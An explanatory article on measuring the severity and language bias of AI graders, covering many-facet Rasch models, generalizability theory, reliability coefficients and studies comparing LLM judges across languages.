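Researchers at the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center have also tried a method that needs no trained scoring network. They used two items from PIRLS 2021, an international reading test for fourth-graders, with more than 14,000 answers per item from 27 countries. GPT-4o translated the answers into English, and another model converted each one into numbers that represent its meaning. For each answer, a program found the three most similar answers and used their human scores to predict its score. With more weight given to answers that had close matches, the predicted and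 actual scores agreed about 88% of the time on one item and 76% on the other. The English-only study had found similar agreement, 87% and 77%.

This method covers almost every answer, whereas the conventional study covers 200 English ones. But the similar figures don't prove that the two methods detect the same problems. The three most similar answers may come from the same country, in which case their scores would reflect the same lenient or strict grading. The researchers also chose the number of similar answers partly because it gave high agreement. Comparing each answer only with answers from other countries would be a better test of differences between graders.

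### How translation can repair or damage an answer

A translation can turn a misspelled answer into a clear one. One pupil who meant "gravity" wrote 地新影力, which contains two wrong characters that sound like the right ones in 地心引力. Human graders gave the answer credit. Google Translate produced "Dixin influence", but ChatGPT, which was also given the question, produced "Gravity". The network would probably mark the first translation wrong and the second right.

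The same use of context can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Jung found that ChatGPT sometimes replaced an answer it could not interpret with a correct one. On the gravity item, this caused all 10 disagreements in one country's test sample and 12 of 15 in another's. The graders had correctly failed these answers, but the network passed the translations, so the graders look too strict in the agreement statistics.

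Misspellings that can't be translated can have the opposite effect, making a grader look too lenient when the grader recognises the intended word but the translation loses it. In another country, 25 of the 26 disagreements on this item involved heavily misspelled answers. Google Translate also sometimes chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous key word. Many of these problems arose in languages with little text for training translation systems, so the check is least reliable where independent evidence about the grading may be hardest to find.

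To limit invented answers, Jung's team told ChatGPT to write "uncertain" when it could not translate something. They then resubmitted the answers marked "uncertain" with instructions designed for misspelled words, which saved some good answers but created another chance for invented ones. They also chose the translation tool for each language partly by its agreement with the human graders. This is reasonable for building an accurate scorer, but it could hide some of the differences that a check on the graders should find.

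English answers didn't go through translation, so they kept more misspellings than the translated answers, and Jung's team ran an additional spelling program on them. Without it, the network might have marked an English answer wrong for a misspelling that translation would have corrected in a Turkish one. An evaluator who tests an AI grader on translated answers should watch for the same difference and have someone who reads the original language compare a sample of the translations with the originals.

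## How can a grader's severity be separated from the quality of an answer?

Double scoring shows how often two graders agree, but a low score can still come from either a poor answer or a strict grader. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, separates the two by estimating the quality of each answer and the severity of each grader. This works only if graders and answers overlap in the right way. In many AI evaluations, a single AI grader scores each answer once, so no statistical model can separate severity from quality.

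### The many-facet Rasch model

The ordinary Rasch model subtracts an item's difficulty from a test-taker's ability. The many-facet version puts answer quality in the place of ability and subtracts more things, which psychometricians call facets. On a scale such as 1 to 5, it predicts the odds of each score against the score just below it:

log-odds of the next higher score = answer quality − item difficulty − grader severity − step threshold

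The step threshold accounts for some steps on a scale being harder than others. Graders may readily give a 4 instead of a 3 but seldom a 5 instead of a 4. Pass-or-fail grading has only one step, so analysts can set its threshold to zero.

If an answer has a quality of 1.0 logit and the item has a difficulty of 0, a grader with severity 0 passes the answer with a probability of 0.73. With a grader of severity 0.5, the log-odds fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.62.

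On a scale of 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds of −1 and 1, the first grader gives the same answer a 0 about 6% of the time, a 1 about 47% of the time and a 2 about 47% of the time, for an average of 1.40. The stricter grader's average is 1.21.

Severity in this model means a tendency to give lower scores, whatever the scale measures. On a scale of hatefulness, a severe grader rates comments as less hateful than other graders do.

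### A term for each grader in each language

The equation assumes that a grader is equally strict in every language. One more term drops that assumption:

log-odds of the next higher score = answer quality − item difficulty − grader severity − grader-by-language term − step threshold

The grader-by-language term is the grader's extra severity in one language, and it is negative if the grader is more lenient there. Suppose the grader with severity 0 has a term of 0 in English and −0.5 in Swahili. An English answer with a quality of 1.0 logit passes with a probability of 0.73, and an equally good Swahili answer passes with a probability of 0.82. This gap of nine percentage points comes entirely from the grader. For an excellent answer of 3.0 logits, the same leniency raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.97.

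When a grader is more severe with one group of answers than with another group of equally good answers, psychometricians call it differential rater functioning. It is the scoring counterpart of DIF, and analyzing it has the same weakness as a DIF analysis, because the analyst has to know which answers are equally good.

### Which scoring designs make the term estimable

Suppose an evaluator has only one grader, which passes 73% of a model's English answers and 82% of its Swahili ones, a rise of 0.5 in the log-odds of passing. The Swahili answers may be 0.5 logits better, or the grader may be 0.5 logits more lenient in Swahili. Grading more answers of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Neither will regrading the same answers, which only measures how much the grader's scores vary at random.

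A second grader only partly helps to separate severity from quality. Suppose graders A and B both score every answer in each language, and the Swahili answers are not translations of the English ones. The table gives the log-odds of a pass, with the pass rate for a typical answer in brackets.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1.0 (73%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Grader B | 0.7 (67%) | 0.3 (57%) |

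From English to Swahili, A's log-odds rise by 0.1 and B's fall by 0.4. A change in the quality of the answers would have moved both graders equally, so the difference of 0.5 must come from the graders. A has become more lenient relative to B. But the scores are consistent with several accounts of which grader changed:

| Assumption | Change in quality | Change in A's severity | Change in B's severity |
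|---|---|---|---|
| B is equally strict in both languages | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A is equally strict in both languages | +0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| The graders' changes cancel out | −0.15 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both graders are more lenient in Swahili | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The anchor problem of DIF analysis arises again here, with graders in place of items. If the graders are all lenient in the same way, the estimate of answer quality will include that leniency, and adding more graders like them would not reveal it.

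Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, in effect assume that the graders' changes cancel out. They work with average scores instead of logits and calculate each grader's leniency in each language like this:

leniency = grader's average in that language − grader's average over all languages − all graders' average in that language + overall average

For grader A in Swahili, with the log-odds from the example, this gives 1.1 − 1.05 − 0.70 + 0.775 = 0.125. The result for English is −0.125, so A is 0.25 logits more lenient in Swahili than in English, as in the third row. Mahmood and colleagues point out that if every grader scored Swahili answers 5 points too low, the error would cancel out of the formula. Only outside evidence, such as human scores, could reveal it.

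They applied the formula to six AI graders that used prompts in eight languages to score software agents' output on 55 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, for example, gave scores in Spanish about 21 points lower than its own average and the other graders' scores would predict. If the random errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 95% chance that all 48 estimates are within about 10 points of the true values. Because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,400 tasks. An evaluator with 50 answers per language can therefore detect only large effects.

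To detect leniency that all graders share, an evaluator has to link the languages by something other than those graders, such as parallel answers. If someone translates the English answers into Swahili without changing their quality, any change in a grader's scores reflects a change in severity. This comparison works even with a single grader. However, translation can turn a wrong answer into a right one, as ChatGPT sometimes did with TIMSS answers.

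Bilingual graders are another link. If a bilingual grader applies the same standard in both languages, their scores show how the quality of the answers differs between the languages, and the evaluator can compare the other graders' scores with theirs. With several bilingual graders, the evaluator can at least check whether they agree about this difference, but they may still share a bias, such as forgiving more mistakes in a language with few written standards.

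If nothing links the graders, the model cannot separate their severity from the quality of the answers. If one team grades only English and another only Swahili, double scoring within each team doesn't show whether one team is more severe than the other. The cross-country study in TIMSS links graders only through English answers, so it doesn't show how their severity compares when they grade in other languages.

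Not every grader has to score every answer. If graders A and B score some of the same answers, and B and C score others in common, the analyst can compare A with C through B. Human panels usually work this way because grading is expensive. Assigning answers to graders at random within each language also helps, because the graders then receive answers of about the same average quality. Their average scores are therefore comparable even when each answer has only one grader. AI graders are usually cheap enough that all of them can score every answer.

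An experiment on English essays shows why repeated scores are still useful. In *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) took 5,875 school essays and replaced some of the words with Spanish ones or with misspellings. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore language errors, graded the original and altered versions, and graded each original a second time. Essays with the lowest scores on the first run tend to score higher on the next even when unchanged, because some of the first scores were low by chance. In that group, most of the changes seemed to raise scores when the altered essays were compared only with the first scores, but the altered essays had lost a little once the second scores were also taken into account.

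### A scale set by people

Human scores can serve as the outside reference, as they do in *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). The study used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated with ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol first used only the human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment is and how difficult each question is. They then fixed those values and had nine AI models rate 70 of the comments, each of which more than 200 people had rated. Only the AI graders' severities and the step thresholds were left to estimate.

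All nine AI graders were less severe than the median person, which here means that they called comments hateful more readily. Severity was −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, so when GPT-5.4 is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring ratings, GPT-OSS 120B gives the more hateful one about 64% of the time. A scale built only from the AI graders' ratings would have shown these differences between them, but not that all nine were less severe than the median person.

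Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated grader-by-group terms, which have the same form as grader-by-language terms but use the group a comment targets instead of the language. They used 5,990 comments about 14 groups. Of the 126 terms, one for each pairing of grader and group, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine graders rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity would predict. This pattern is measured against a scale set by people, who may have underrated the hatefulness of these comments, so it can't show whether the graders or the people are right.

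Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the AI graders more severe, and the change was significant for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful rating almost in half, a shift of 0.61 logits. This shift was larger than the language effect in the example above, so evaluators comparing languages should keep everything else in the grading prompt the same.

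The step thresholds revealed a problem that agreement statistics had missed. On a working scale, each step is harder than the one before. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the AI graders' thresholds were out of order, so some middle ratings were never the most likely choice for any comment. Yet the graders agreed fairly well with one another about violence. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.76 on that question.

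Removing differences in severity also doesn't guarantee that the quality estimates are right. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one many-facet model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to 17 small AI models' ratings of the same summaries. The AI panel distinguished between summaries more reliably than the people did (0.95 against 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. With only the seven larger AI models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation was 0.69. A panel of AI graders can therefore give precise estimates of something other than what people mean by quality.

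Cong and colleagues then examined the residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the models predicted. Large residuals occurred on different summaries in the AI and human panels, and the correlation between the two panels' residuals was 0.15. The AI graders had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent. By the researchers' definition, 75% of these judgements were hard for the AI panel, compared with 51% for the human panel. If this trouble is worse in some languages, a severity term will not capture it, because the ratings may be erratic without being strict or lenient on average.

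### Severity that is not constant

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, reports the largest differences in severity. Twelve AI graders each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, so the graders' average scores differed by up to 219 points.

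AI graders are usually chosen by their correlation with human scores, which would not have revealed this difference in severity. All twelve graders had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation stays the same when a grader takes 189 points off every essay.

For comparison, Sunkavalli also had 11 of the graders score 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored. The people's averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the AI graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the essay set. A spread among 11 graders will naturally be wider than a gap between two, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for that, was still 8 to 15 times larger for the AI graders.

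A grader's severity can change when its developer updates the model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average Portuguese essay score by 133 points. If an evaluator graded the English answers before such an update and the Swahili answers after it, the change in severity would look like a language gap. Grading all languages with the same version over the same few days avoids this.

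A grader's severity may also depend on the answer. As Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) explain in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, the standard many-facet model assumes that severity doesn't vary with the answer and that all graders are equally consistent. Their model relaxes both assumptions. It lets a grader's severity vary between items and between the people being assessed, and it accounts for the influence of whatever the grader scored just before. This requires many more parameters, and therefore more data.

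Sunkavalli found signs that the AI graders compress the scale. On average, their scores were 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human grader underrated. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on the English essays, sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the AI scores with a second person's. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and reversed in the fourth.

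Score compression can look like a grader-by-language effect. If a grader adds points to weak answers and takes them from strong ones in the same way in both languages, it will seem more lenient in Swahili when the model under test writes weaker answers there. An analyst who has human scores can guard against this by comparing answers of similar quality, just as a DIF analysis compares test-takers with similar total scores.

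### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory answers a related question without logits. It divides the variance of raw scores into components, each with its own source, and uses them to predict how dependable the scores would be under another grading plan. Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays give these components:

| Source of variance | Variance | Share | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
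| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Graders' severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Grader and topic combined | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Grader and essay combined | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated scoring by one grader | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

The topic and essay components measure the differences that the scores should reflect. Together they make up 60% of the variance, so a single score from a randomly chosen grader has a dependability of 0.60. If the same grader scores each essay three times, only the last component shrinks, to a third of its size, and dependability rises to 0.63. If three different graders score each essay once, all four components that involve graders shrink to a third, and dependability rises to 0.82. Calling three AI models once each therefore raises dependability far more than calling one model three times.

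A coefficient can leave out severity. Sunkavalli also calculated one for each grader alone, counting only the variation between repeated scores as error. Nine of the twelve graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.80 with a single call, which shows that they repeat their own scores closely.

To study languages, an analyst would replace topics with languages, and the grader-by-topic component would become generalizability theory's version of the grader-by-language term. In the table, the grader-by-topic component corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 points, so a grader's severity changed little between topics. Languages may well differ more than essay topics in one language do.

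The grader-by-language component measures how large these effects typically are across the panel, but only the many-facet model shows which grader is lenient in which language. Neither method detects leniency toward a language that all the graders share. In a generalizability analysis, that leniency becomes part of the language component, along with any real difference in answer quality.

### Reliability coefficients for a single grader

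Some researchers have borrowed reliability coefficients that need only one grader and no correct scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why these say little about the grader. One of them is KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures whether the items on a test rank people consistently:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

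K is the number of items, and p is the share of successes on each. When an AI grader checks answers against a list, the answers take the place of people and the points on the list that of items, but the formula has no term for the grader.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers, each against a list of ten points. Zhu built the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the reliability coefficient KR-20 was almost the same for the AI grader's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231), yet 4.7% of the grader's verdicts were wrong. The grader accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

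The near-equality is partly luck, as Zhu acknowledges. Random errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this grader's errors clustered in ways that raised it again. With only 13 questions remaining, the data can't rule out a difference of 0.05 between the two coefficients. The argument depends on the fact that a perfect grader would also have scored only 0.52 on these answers, not on how closely the coefficients match.

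KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ. Here each point was present in about 55% of the answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) is about 2.47. The total scores have a standard deviation of about 2.16, so KR-20 is 0.52. If the answers varied more and the standard deviation were 3, KR-20 would be 0.81 with the same quality of grading. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.7%.

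Comparing KR-20 across languages would be misleading. If a model's Swahili answers are nearly all poor, they differ little from one another, so KR-20 will be low in Swahili even if the grading is perfect.

Zhu concludes that a claim about the grader requires either correct scores for a sample or a design that varies something about the grading, such as the wording of the instructions. The second option needs more than a few variations. In simulated studies with three wordings, the estimates of the variance due to wording averaged 0.18, but their standard deviation across studies was also 0.18. A study with three languages or three graders would have much the same problem.

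Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did vary the wording. They gave seven AI graders the same texts and images to score with an original prompt and three slightly altered ones, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, a relative of the many-facet model:

log-odds of at least a given score = discrimination × (answer quality − threshold for that score)

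Each version of the prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds, but an answer's quality is the same under all of them. Parallel answers follow the same logic, and an evaluator could use the same model with languages in place of prompts.

Their measure of prompt sensitivity groups the answers that receive the same score under a prompt, calculates the variance in estimated quality within each group, and averages these variances. It then compares the averages across prompts by dividing their standard deviation by their mean, and the result should be below 0.10. GPT-4o met this standard when rating the fluency of summaries, with 0.06, while the smaller GPT-4o mini had 0.60. No grader met it on images, where values ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

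This measure can miss a change in severity. Suppose one version of the prompt lowers every score by exactly one point. The answers that used to get a 4 now all get a 3, but they are still the same group with the same variance, so the measure is zero. The model's thresholds would show the change, so they are the numbers to use when checking whether a grader is stricter in one language.

Choi and colleagues also calculate a reliability coefficient, the share of variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and interpret a value below 0.7 as a fundamental weakness of the grader. Zhu objects that the coefficient depends on how varied the answers are. Choi and colleagues' own results suggest that it also depends on the rating scale. When the same seven graders rated the naturalness of dialogues, the coefficient ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95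 on a five-point scale.

### Which of these studies vary language

Most of these studies show that the methods work on AI graders but do not estimate a grader-by-language effect. The comments in Sachdeva and Boudol's study are largely in English, and Cong and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Zhu do not compare languages. Mahmood and colleagues do estimate this effect, for the language of the grading prompt.

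Sunkavalli compared AI graders on Portuguese and English essays and found that their relative severity changed between the two sets. The shifts ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and Sunkavalli flagged 5 of the 11 graders for their shifts. But the two sets also differed in genre, scoring guide, scale and human graders. When Sunkavalli kept the Portuguese essays but replaced five separate scores with a single overall score, severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41. Changing the scoring guide alone can therefore shift severity about as much as switching between the two sets of essays.

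The study with the most languages, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), uses about 1.07 million scores from four AI graders across nine prompting strategies and 27 languages. The choice of grader accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and particular combinations of the two for another 5.6%. A separate analysis attributed 4.3% to language. The main analysis has no term for the interaction between grader and language, so it can't show whether some graders are more lenient than others in particular languages.

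Mehrabi and colleagues' results for translation tasks show how much a language component can depend on the answers being graded. Language accounted for 32.5% of the variance in scores across three datasets, but only 3.0% without the dataset of machine translations, whose quality differed between languages. The other two datasets contained human translations, which are more likely to be equally good in every language. The team has released the scores, so other researchers could use these human translations to estimate the missing term.

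## Do AI graders score the same content differently in different languages?

They often do, but which languages score higher depends on the task. When a grader scores one answer at a time, weak answers tend to get higher scores in languages with less text online. When a grader chooses between an English answer and one in another language, it tends to pick the English one, at least if the question is in English.

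Most of the experiments use parallel answers. A researcher translates an answer and gives both versions to the same grader, so a change in the score has two possible sources:

change in score = extra leniency in the new language + change in quality caused by the translation

If the second term is zero, the design provides the link between languages that a many-facet model needs. The main doubt about these experiments is whether that term is zero.

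### Half a point on a five-point scale

Zhou and colleagues used this design with 23 languages and eight AI graders. Four were general-purpose language models that gave scores from 1 to 5, and four were reward models. The questions and answers came from RewardBench, an English collection in which each question has a better and a worse answer, and from M-RewardBench, its translation into other languages. They compared scores only on the worse answers, which vary more in score and rarely reach the top of the scale. They used 100 of these from each of four categories: chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety.

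The table shows average scores for some of the languages. The reward models' scores are standardised, so only the differences between languages are meaningful.

| Language | General-purpose models, 1 to 5 | Reward models, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
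| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The gap between Hindi and Italian was about half a point. The differences between languages were statistically significant for every grader. Scores were also higher for languages with a smaller share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive. For the reward models, the rank correlation between share and score was −0.81.

The graders agreed more on which languages scored highest and lowest than on the size of the shifts. The language averages of two reward models built on the same Llama model correlated at 0.59, but the correlation was close to zero for some other pairs of graders. Each grader therefore seems to have its own pattern of leniency across languages in addition to a shared one.

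The general-purpose models received their instructions in the language of the answer, so the instructions may have caused part of their shift. Mahmood and colleagues found that changing only the prompt's language can change scores a lot. But reward models receive no instructions, and their scores shifted too.

Two other graders, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on the safety and harder chat questions, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. All of these graders are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently. None of the 23 languages has as little text online as Swahili or Yoruba, so the trend may not extend to languages like those.

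### Why ranking accuracy misses the shift

Developers usually test a grader on pairs of answers and count how often it gives the better one the higher score. This pairwise accuracy cannot reveal a grader that adds the same amount to every score in one language. If the amount is b, then

(better + b) − (worse + b) = better − worse

The difference is the same, so the ranking is too. Suppose that a grader adds 0.5 points to every Hindi answer, and that answers need at least 3 points to pass:

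| Pair | English, better and worse | Hindi, better and worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 and 2.8 | 4.7 and 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 and 2.4 | 4.4 and 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 and 3.1 | 3.9 and 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 and 2.6 | 4.1 and 3.1 |

The grader ranks all four pairs correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But it passes one of the four worse answers in English and three in Hindi. Pairwise accuracy misses this difference, and so does a DIF analysis.

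Zhou and colleagues measured the consequences by setting one pass mark for all languages at the median score. On the harder chat questions, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured languages were 43 percentage points apart, averaged over the four reward models. The gap was 37 points on safety, 34 on chat and 20 on reasoning. One reward model ranked safety pairs with similar accuracy in English (93%) and Ukrainian (87%), but it accepted 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. As a safety filter, it would let through far more unacceptable answers in Ukrainian.

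Pairwise accuracy was above 90% for only some graders and languages, although the paper's summary gives it as above 90% overall. On the chat and safety questions, the graders' averages ranged from about 80% to 91%. One reward model fell from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew chat, hardly better than guessing. If it had only raised or lowered all Hebrew scores by the same amount, its accuracy would not have changed, so it must also have been worse at telling good Hebrew answers from bad ones.

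Subtracting each language's average shift from its scores reduced the acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to items that a grader scores differently in particular languages. This interaction between language and item made up 18.8% of the variance left after the subtraction. But a rough calculation suggests that, with only 100 items per category, this much interaction would produce a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages even if no language had an overall advantage. Using more items per category might therefore remove most of the remaining gap.

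### Is the grader's uncertainty the cause?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that graders give higher scores in languages they are less proficient in because an uncertain grader has a less definite representation of a good answer and applies a lower standard.

The paper's main measure of uncertainty is how improbable a text is according to a language model, calculated by adding up the negative logarithm of the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). The reward models gave higher scores to languages with higher totals. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the four reward models combined and 0.35 to 0.67 for each one separately.

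These totals are hard to interpret. For one Llama-based reward model, they average 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token is about 34 in both. A model guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would average only 11.8, so the calculation may contain an error. Because the average per token hardly varies, the total is also little more than a count of tokens. It shows that languages split into more tokens get higher scores, which is weaker evidence about uncertainty.

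Other measures avoid this problem. For two of the general-purpose models, the researchers sampled five judgements of each answer and measured how much the judgements differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Two measures from inside a reward model gave correlations of 0.43 and 0.73. The link between uncertainty and leniency is therefore probably real, although languages with little text online share many other traits that could explain it.

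Uncertainty does not seem to be the whole cause. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, knowing the language helped predict the score even after the researchers controlled for how improbable the text was. Language explained an additional 1% to 19% of the variance.

If uncertainty raised scores directly, less probable answers within a single language should also score higher. They did on reasoning and safety questions, but on chat questions three of the four reward models tended to score them lower. This test is imperfect too, because longer answers count as less probable overall and may be better or worse for other reasons. The cause of the leniency is still unknown.

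### Good answers marked down, bad answers marked up

Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answers, so their results could mean that graders are lenient in some languages or that they are worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) scored both kinds in *MM-Eval*. They used reading-comprehension tests that humans had translated into 122 languages, with 50 examples per language. The good version was the original test, and the bad version combined a passage, question and answer choices from different tests, so the parts did not match.

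In languages with less text online, the good versions scored lower and the bad ones higher. The grader Prometheus 2 gave one good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback described the question as unrelated to the passage. It gave one scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where its feedback cited how well the passage supported the question. Both pieces of feedback described features that the text did not have.

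Son and colleagues summarise a grader's consistency in one number:

consistency = average over all languages of (score gap in that language / largest score gap in any language)

The score gap is the average for good versions minus the average for bad ones. If it is 4 points in English, 3 in Hindi and 2 in Amharic, consistency is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. The commercial graders scored about 0.8 or more, while open models had trouble exceeding 0.6. But like pairwise accuracy, consistency does not detect a uniform shift in one language's scores, so adding a point to every Amharic score would leave it at 0.75.

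A narrower range of scores explains only part of the earlier results. In the chat category, the worse answers averaged 3.72 in English, already above the middle of the scale, and 4.14 in Hindi. If Hindi scores had only moved towards the middle, that average would have been lower than in English. Graders therefore seem to be more lenient in some languages, as well as less able to tell better answers from worse ones.

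Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five graders only correct reference answers, from five tasks in a total of 25 languages. A perfect grader would have accepted all of them, so grading mistakes could only lower the scores. The design could have detected the harshness towards good answers that Son and colleagues describe, but not leniency towards bad ones.

The paper's main result is low consistency across languages, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Each language counts as a separate grader. The average kappa is about 0.3 in the paper's summary, but the figures in its main table average 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages than for languages such as Arabic and Telugu. The model trained specifically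 for multilingual use was no more consistent than the others.

These kappas make some of the graders look more erratic than they were, because kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The acceptance rates and kappas in the paper make it possible to work out how often the verdicts in two languages agreed:

| Grader and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
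|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answering questions about a text | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, answering questions about a text | 79% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5's verdicts changed with the language far less often than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-3.5 has a much lower kappa. Llama 3.3, however, was inconsistent, since its 69% agreement is barely above the 67% expected by chance.

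The same thing happened in a safety study, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). Six graders assessed 356 English answers and their machine translations into five languages. When GPT-4o mini judged whether financial and other professional advice was helpful, its verdicts agreed across languages 99.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20. When Command-A judged whether the same answers contained enough warnings, agreement was only 70%, but alpha was higher, at 0.39. Comparing graders requires both numbers and the average score in each language.

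### Choosing between two answers in one language

When two answers are in the same language, a grader choosing the better one cannot favour either for its language, but it may choose less accurately in some languages than in others. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested this with 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair clearly follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 mini translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve every mistake. Four graders then chose the better answer in each version of each pair, once with the answers in their original order and once with the order swapped.

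All four graders were most accurate in English. If a tie counts as half right, their accuracy ranged from 78.8% to 90.5% in English and from 72.8% to 87.8% in Chinese. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts on the Chinese or mixed versions differed from the English verdicts.

Some of these changes were improvements. With GPT-4.1 mini as grader, 14.1% of verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right between English and Chinese, and accuracy without credit for ties fell by 6.2 points. So about 10% of the verdicts must have become wrong and about 4% right.

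The graders were also unstable within English. When Yin swapped the order of the two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 13.6% of the English pairs, while translation into Chinese changed 14.2% of its verdicts. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 9.3% and 11.1%. The rate of changed verdicts alone is therefore weak evidence of a language effect. The loss of accuracy is better evidence, because random instability would not consistently make the graders more accurate in English.

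*Fairness or Fluency?*, the study that found the lowest accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba, used professionally translated multiple-choice questions. For each of 11,478 questions, seven graders had to pick the right answer over a wrong one. The study found a smaller gap between English and the other languages in subjects such as mathematics and engineering than in the humanities and social sciences.

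The results depend on the graders' subject knowledge as well as their grading ability. To choose the right answer to an economics question, the grader needs some knowledge of economics and has to understand the question, just as the model under test would. A grader that reads Swahili poorly might do better if it also had a reference answer. The graders also had to reply with a single digit, without giving any reasoning.

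### Choosing between languages

A grader can show a preference for a language directly when it compares an answer in English with one in another language. The same researchers had the right answer in English half of the time and in the other language the other half. This lets them separate preference from knowledge:

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

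If a grader is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, its preference for English is 20 points. An inaccurate grader with no language preference would do equally badly in both cases, so its preference would be zero.

The graders were instructed to ignore the language of the answers. When the question was in English, most still preferred the English answer. When the question was in the other language, their choices varied. Aya Expanse still chose the English answer almost every time it had a preference, while M-Prometheus usually preferred the answer in the language of the question. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore be a preference for answers in the same language as the question.

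The researchers also tested whether graders simply prefer text to which they assign a higher probability. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between an answer's improbability and the preference for it was weak, at about −0.3 to −0.4. The language of the answers still mattered after accounting for this, most of all for Yoruba.

Yin found no general preference for English when four AI graders compared the better English answer to each question with its Chinese translation. The graders called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they did choose, all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku picked English in 15% of its choices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 42%.

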